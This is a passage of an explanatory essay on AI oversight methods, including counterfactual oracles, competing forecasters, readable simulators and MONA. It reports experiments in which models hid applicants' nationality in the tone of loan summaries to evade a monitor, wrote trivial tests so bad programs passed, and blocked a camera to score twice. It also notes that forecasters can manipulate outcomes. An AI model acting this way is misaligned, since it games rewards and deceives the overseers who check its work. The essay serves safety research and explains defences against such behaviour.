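A system that chose its forecast to maximise its expected score would announce that a run was certain. The announcement would very probably cause a run, but it would still be inaccurate because the run would not be certain. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, when forecasts affect results, the best-scoring forecast generally differs from what the forecaster believes will happen after publishing it. In their simulations, the difference often exceeded 5 to 10 per cent.

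Whether a real system would behave this way depends on how developers train it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if developers repeatedly retrain it to match the outcomes that followed its earlier forecasts, without rewarding it for influencing events, it will end up at or near an accurate forecast. But that forecast need not lead to a good outcome. In the bank example, a system that always publishes the chance produced by its last forecast will drift to 10 per cent if it starts a little below 60, and to 90 per cent if it starts a little above, and its record would look equally accurate in both cases.

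Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a design that removes the incentive to influence readers. An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. Occasionally, at random, the surrounding software hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and scores the answer automatically. Whenever people do read the answer, the oracle gets a score of zero:

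reward = score of the answer if nobody reads it, 0 if somebody does

This is called a counterfactual oracle. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that it works because events in the world where people read the answer don't affect the reward, so the oracle has nothing to gain by changing that world.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the actual profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 and the network predicted 6, the company made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what profits would be if its predictions were not published, but its published predictions remained wrong because they did not account for the effect of publication.

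That is often the right question for a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. The question is less useful for advice, because a person wants to know what will happen if she follows the advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that an oracle can give a useful answer about whether a treatment will work only if doctors test the treatment when the answer stays hidden. The newspaper could instead ask for a forecast under each action that people might take in response. Hudson points out that this removes the self-fulfilling effect but brings back the forecaster's incentive to steer the choice between actions.

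### Competing forecasters

Hudson's own solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each by how much it beats the other. The hospital uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each option, then chooses the option that looks best. Suppose both forecasters correctly report B's chance of a cure as 0.25 but report A's as 0.2 when it is really 0.5. The hospital chooses B, and they tie. If one of them reports A's true chance instead, the hospital chooses A, and the honest forecaster has an expected error of 0.25 while the other has 0.34. The honest one wins by 0.09, so an agreement to mislead the hospital is unstable.

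Neither forecaster gains by steering the hospital towards a more predictable treatment, because that makes the task easier for both. Hudson proves that with this scoring the hospital can always give the best treatment and never needs to choose one at random. In simple experiments, training on this objective also removed manipulative behaviour that models had already learned.

Nobody has to explain how either forecaster works. Like debate, the method sets one system against another, but the outcome decides the winner, so eloquence is no advantage. The main proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, but in practice they might share a mistake. Two models trained on the same hospital's records could both rate asthmatic patients as safe to send home, and their agreement would not be evidence that the forecast was right.

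The method also needs someone to observe the true result. In the SmartVault, two competing predictors would both forecast a video of a diamond on its pedestal, and both would be right about the video. Better incentives can make a forecaster report honestly on what the scorer measures, but give it no reason to reveal what the scorer cannot observe.

### Past cases and readable simulators

Scoring forecasts only on past cases is a simpler way to avoid the incentive problem. A model predicting what happened to patients treated in 2019 cannot change their outcomes, so its training never rewards it for influencing anyone. This method does not require an explanation of the model, but it does require an argument that the next case resembles the old ones. Hudson warns that a model trained entirely on historical data might still start steering results once it is in use and its forecasts can affect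 them. A good record on old cases would not reveal this, just as laboratory tests did not reveal how Volkswagen's cars behaved on the road.

The best past cases for testing a model's forecasts are randomised trials whose results the model has not seen. If it forecast many of them accurately, there would be some reason to trust its forecast for the next similar trial, even if nobody understood the model.

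An opaque AI system could also write a simulator that people can read. If it wrote the two-rule model of an epidemic, a modeller could check the assumption that closing schools halves the infection rate, and would not need to trust the system. This approach relies heavily on explaining how the simulator represents the world, but people don't need to understand the reasoning of the system that wrote it.

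People may be able to read all of a simulator's code and still not know what its parts represent. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code and enough computing power to run it. We would still have to work out which parts of the simulation correspond to people and diamonds. They think this might take a few years, compared with perhaps tens of thousands to discover the rules by ordinary science. They have no general answer to how people would recognise the right correspondence for any such model.

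The epidemic model avoids this difficulty because its quantities are infections and recoveries, which people care about. A learned simulator might predict better with quantities that don't correspond to anything people recognise. Its users would then need a reporter, as the diamond's owner did.

### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take a different approach, in which people forecast the usefulness of each step that an AI system proposes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns whatever sequence of actions earns the most reward in total. It can therefore learn an early step whose only purpose is to make a later one score well, even if nobody notices the trick. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each step on

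reward = immediate reward + overseer's approval

To set the approval, the overseer estimates how much the step will help later, without seeing the results. The agent can learn long plans only if each step makes sense to the overseer at the time.

One experiment used an older language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to decide on invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time.

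After ordinary training, the model scored higher than was possible without using nationality, although it hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a 38-year-old teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the model wrote a favourable summary that described her profession as stable. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the model wrote a warning that her finances needed "careful consideration" and suggested verifying her employment history. Either summary would have looked like a reasonable account of her finances to someone who hadn't seen the other.

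The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its performance. The other two experiments had similar results:

| Task | After ordinary training | After training with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Trivial tests and bad programs that passed them | Lower measured reward, but better programs |
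| Push one box into a hole in front of a camera | Blocked the camera with a box, then scored with both boxes | Pushed in one box |

The box task is a small version of the SmartVault. MONA avoided the trick without anyone having to detect it, because blocking the camera did not look useful to the overseer. These settings were very simple, though, and the two with language models had only two steps each.

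The method fails if the approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers passed each rewritten application to a fixed decision program and approved the rewriting if the decision was correct. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues warn that something similar could happen if an overseer asked a prediction market how useful a step would be. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the step without knowing why it worked, which would defeat the purpose of asking for approval.

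MONA therefore relies on people's understanding more than the other methods do. The overseer has to see why a step would help, so the steps must be small enough to judge. The agent may explain each step first, but Farquhar and colleagues cautioned that this gives it more opportunity to mislead the overseer within a single step, which MONA does not prevent. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because it has a drawback they thought was justified only for more dangerous systems.

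The drawback of MONA is that an agent trained with it cannot easily learn good plans that people do not understand. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. Giving up such moves would be pointless in Go, where the rules determine who has won. A city considering an irreversible plan has no such check, so it might reasonably give up some brilliant plans to avoid a disastrous one that it could not tell apart from them.
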